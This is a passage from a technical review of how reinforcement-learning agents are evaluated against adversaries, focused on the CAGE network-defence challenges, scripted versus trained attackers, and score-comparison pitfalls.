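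The average over the worst few per cent of attackers, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), lets the tester choose a point between these extremes. In the example, averaging over the worst 5% ranks the agents B, A, C, while averaging over the worst 20% puts A first. The percentage also affects the ranking of the real agents on Walker2d, where Advis does better than SA-Reg when the average covers the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and worse when it covers more. Andam and colleagues recommend a small percentage where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where ordinary performance matters too.

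The same choice arises in training. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physical conditions to impossible values. An agent that trains for the worst case will sacrifice performance in real flight to do better in conditions it will never meet. They therefore trained several adversaries and had the agent learn only from the few it performed worst against. On all three of their robots, this gave better results against newly trained adversaries than learning equally from every adversary in the group, and better results than training with a single adversary.

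## Network defence: agents scored against three scripted attackers

What is averaged also matters with only three opponents. The CAGE Challenges are public competitions to build agents that defend a simulated computer network. The first two scored every entry against the same three scripted attackers, and later studies tested how much such scores depend on the scripts.

### The task and the winning score

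The network has 13 machines in three groups, the last of which contains a critical server. The attacker starts with control of one user's machine, which the defender can't take back, and tries to reach and disrupt the critical server. On each turn the defender takes one action, such as inspecting a machine, removing malicious software, setting up a decoy or restoring a machine to a clean state. The defender has only partial information about where the attacker is.

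Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the defender's reward for each turn of the second challenge:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d

Here h is the number of ordinary machines the attacker fully controls, including the one it started with, and s is the number of servers it fully controls. If the defender restores a machine on that turn, r is 1, and if the attacker disrupts the critical server, d is 1. A perfect score is zero. The defender loses 1.2 points a turn when the attacker controls three ordinary machines and one server. Restoring the server loses the defender one point, but it otherwise loses a point every turn the server stays under the attacker's control.

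The B-line attacker knows the layout of the network and takes a direct route to the critical server. The Meander attacker has to explore, and tries to take over each group of machines before moving to the next. The Sleep attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender wastes points on restoring healthy machines.

Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the entry that won the first challenge. It played 1,000 episodes in each of nine settings, with these average scores:

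| Attacker | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 |
| Meander | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 |
| Sleep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine scores add up to −24.94, an average of about −2.77. The average over the six settings with an active attacker is −4.16, a 50% larger loss that comes from excluding the inert attacker and not from any change in how the defender played.

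The inert attacker seldom affects who wins, because almost every entry to the second challenge scored zero against it, but the balance between the other two attackers can change the winner. In 100-step episodes of that challenge, the top entry scored about −13.8 against B-line and −16.6 against Meander, while the runner-up scored −11.4 and −19.4. With equal weights, the top entry averages −15.2 and the runner-up −15.4. If B-line made up 60% of the episodes, the runner-up would lead with an average of −14.6, against −14.9 for the top entry.

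Average scores can't establish whether the attacker ever compromised the critical server. Foley and colleagues infer from their scores that, on average, it never did, because the defender loses 10 points for each turn of disruption. But a defender that lost 3 points in 95% of episodes and 105 in the rest would also average about −8.1.

### Defenders that specialise in one attacker

The winning entry contains two specialists, one trained against B-line and the other against Meander. A controller, trained against both, chooses which specialist acts at each step. Foley and colleagues tested the parts separately:

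| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller with both specialists | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Random choice of specialist | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each specialist does badly against the attacker it wasn't trained against. The controller does about as well against each attacker as the specialist trained for it, so it is good at telling the two scripts apart. That is enough to win the competition, but it doesn't show how the entry would perform against a third attacker.

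A defender trained against both attackers can still do worse against each than one trained against that attacker alone. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK* using MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of the second challenge. The defender trained only against B-line scored −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. The one trained only against Meander scored −79.0 against B-line and −61.0 against Meander. The one trained against both scored −40.2 against B-line and −79.2 against Meander.

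McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training reduces the damage from a change of attacker. The mixed-trained agent did outperform specialists facing an attacker they had not trained on in every comparison they made. However, its worst score was no better than the Meander specialist's, and when the test mixed the two attackers, it averaged −60.2, very close to the B-line specialist's −61.4.

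The effect of training on both attackers also varies with the defender's design. *SoK*'s mixed defender did worse against Meander than the specialist did. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender that represents the network as a graph did slightly better against Meander after training on both attackers than after training on Meander alone.

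Kiely and colleagues counted how often 16 entries to the second challenge chose each type of action. Some entries changed strategy depending on the attacker. The runner-up relied heavily on one type of decoy against B-line, but used a wider range of decoys and restored more machines against Meander. Kiely and colleagues found this sensible, because B-line sticks to one plan and a few well-chosen decoys can keep delaying it.

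A good defender should respond to what the attacker does, so changing strategy is not a fault in itself. The counts can't show whether an agent has learned to respond to threats in general or only to these two scripts. Finding out requires testing the agent against an attacker it hasn't faced.

### A less efficient attacker that did more damage

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), who developed the runner-up, built such an attacker in *Beyond CAGE* by making one change to Meander. Meander normally avoids machines it has already taken over, but their version, RandomMeander, picks at random from all the machines it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls. They tested their six competition entries and some simple defenders against it for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table shows a selection.

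| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 |
| Only restores machines | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Runner-up in the challenge | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single policy trained on both attackers | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Weakest of the six entries | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The simple defenders lost fewer points to RandomMeander, which suggests it is a weaker attacker. Yet five of the six trained defenders lost more to it, by 11% to 65%. They still did far better than the simple defenders, so they had learned a good deal that also worked against RandomMeander.

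Wolk and colleagues attribute the drop to RandomMeander's unpredictability and to its returning to machines it has lost, which the agents had never seen an attacker do. Returning complicates the comparison because it wastes time against a defender that does nothing but helps against one that keeps removing the attacker. RandomMeander may therefore be harder for any competent defender, even one trained against it. Training a defender against RandomMeander would show how much of the loss was avoidable, as retraining did for the lazy enemy in Pong.

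Changes to the network did more harm than the new attacker. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names of two servers, the runner-up's total loss over the six active settings tripled, from 57.1 to 172.3. Each of the agent's inputs describes a particular machine, so the agent had learned facts about individual machines that the swap made false. Adding extra routes through the network, which Wolk and colleagues consider a more realistic change, increased the loss by only about 25%. A defender that copes with new attackers may still depend on the network layout it trained on.

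### An attacker that picks its targets at random

Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) studied changing network layouts in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, using a simpler simulator called Yawning Titan. Their attacker is close to a random adversary. At each step it picks a machine at random, and every third step it can make an attack that always succeeds. The defender either makes one machine harder to attack or restores one. Its reward at each step is the share of machines the attacker doesn't control, up to a total of 100 points over 100 steps.

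The defender can't learn a fixed route or predict the next target from a script, so it has to protect the whole network. This is useful for testing whether skills transfer between networks. Defenders trained on random 10-machine networks averaged 96.3 on 20-machine networks, the same as defenders trained on networks of that size.

An attacker that picks targets at random doesn't plan or react to the defence. If ten machines are within reach and the defender has just left one exposed, it picks that one only a tenth of the time, while an attacker that watched the defender could pick it every time. The attacker also has nothing to plan for, because Symes Thompson and colleagues switched off the option to make some machines more valuable than others. They kept the attacker fixed because they were studying networks, and suggest that training for real use would need a range of attackers, perhaps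 including one trained against the defender.

Even against this attacker, the defenders occasionally failed. Those trained on 40-machine networks scored an average of 92.8 on 10-machine networks, and three-quarters of their scores were above 93, but the lowest was 16.1.

### The case for scripted attackers

Scripted attackers remain common for practical reasons. They need no training, so the organisers of the second challenge could run 9,000 episodes for each entry. A developer can rerun the same attack after changing one part of the defender. Because the attackers follow rules written by people, researchers can often explain a result, as Kiely and colleagues did with the decoys. Every team can also use the same script, whereas an attacker trained against one team's defender may be a poor test of another's.

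Writing a good new attacker is also difficult. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) gives this as the reason for testing its defender only against the attackers supplied with the second challenge. It trains the defender against one attacker and tests it against the other.

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument. Their guidance draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They recommend fixed attackers for debugging and early experiments, when a developer needs to know whether a change in score came from the defender. After that, they want simulators to offer attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies or adapt. They also advise developers to train each defender several times with different random seeds, and to report which machines the attacker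 reached as well as the average reward.

The existing scripts need only a small extension to switch strategies. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes RedSwitch, which begins as Meander and changes to B-line after a random number of steps. As with the mixed scripts in StarCraft, the defender has to identify which strategy it is facing, but here it has to do so again after the switch.

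McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning in cybersecurity and judged that 23 did not address conditions that would change in practice. The most common failure was to ignore changes in other actors' behaviour, for example by assuming that an attacker's behaviour was fixed.

A shared script doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the fourth challenge, in which a team of five agents defends a larger network against one default script. The standard evaluation fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the defenders' own choices, so two runs of the same policy could differ by up to 14.9 points. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. Rice and colleagues also examined five published tables comparing defenders or attackers, and none gave enough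 detail to compare its numbers with another team's.

### Attackers trained against finished defenders

Studies from 2026 have trained attackers against finished CAGE 4 defenders. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) froze four defenders and trained a language model to plan attacks against each one, with a second model turning the plans into programs. They also trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker with PPO. The table gives the defenders' average scores.

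| Defender | Default script | PPO attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, expert version | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

The language-model attacker increased the defenders' losses by an average of 628%, and the PPO attacker by 36%. Against the second version of H-MARL, the PPO attacker did much less damage than the default script. The PPO attacker's results, like those of the failed attack in Sumo Ants, give only a loose lower bound on exploitability.

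The better method also depended on the simulator. In CyberWheel, which has a different network and scoring system, the defender's score fell from 4,575 against the default script to 36 against the language-model attacker and −66 against the PPO attacker.

It is less clear how much of the damage came from tailoring the attack to each defender. Without this training, the same language model increased the CAGE 4 defenders' losses by 183%, though that figure excludes programs that failed to run. Rice and colleagues also wrote an attacker by hand, without training, in the format *Trident*'s planner uses. It spends more of its time on actions that reduce the defenders' scores. H-MARL's expert version scored −843 against it, almost the same as its −850 against the trained attacker. The score of KEEP, another well-known defender, fell from −187 to −1,116.

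For H-MARL, then, most of the loss may come from a script that is more damaging in general. Testing each trained attacker on the other three defenders would help separate the two explanations. In both cases, testing with the default script greatly underestimated how badly the defender could do, although it may still rank defenders correctly. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) compared H-MARL with other defenders against four scripted attackers, and the expert version of H-MARL came first against all four.

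Another test of the expert version shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's training. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) describes an attacker that combines a language model, which sets goals, with a reinforcement-learning controller, which carries them out. Four versions of this attacker took over at least one more machine in 91% to 100% of 200 episodes. Taking over one machine is a lenient measure of success, and the study gives no comparable figure for the default script, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much damage the defenders allowed.

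The controller trained without a language model succeeded in none of its 200 episodes. It had learned to repeat one scouting action almost all the time. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed its rewards for the combined system and did not adjust them.
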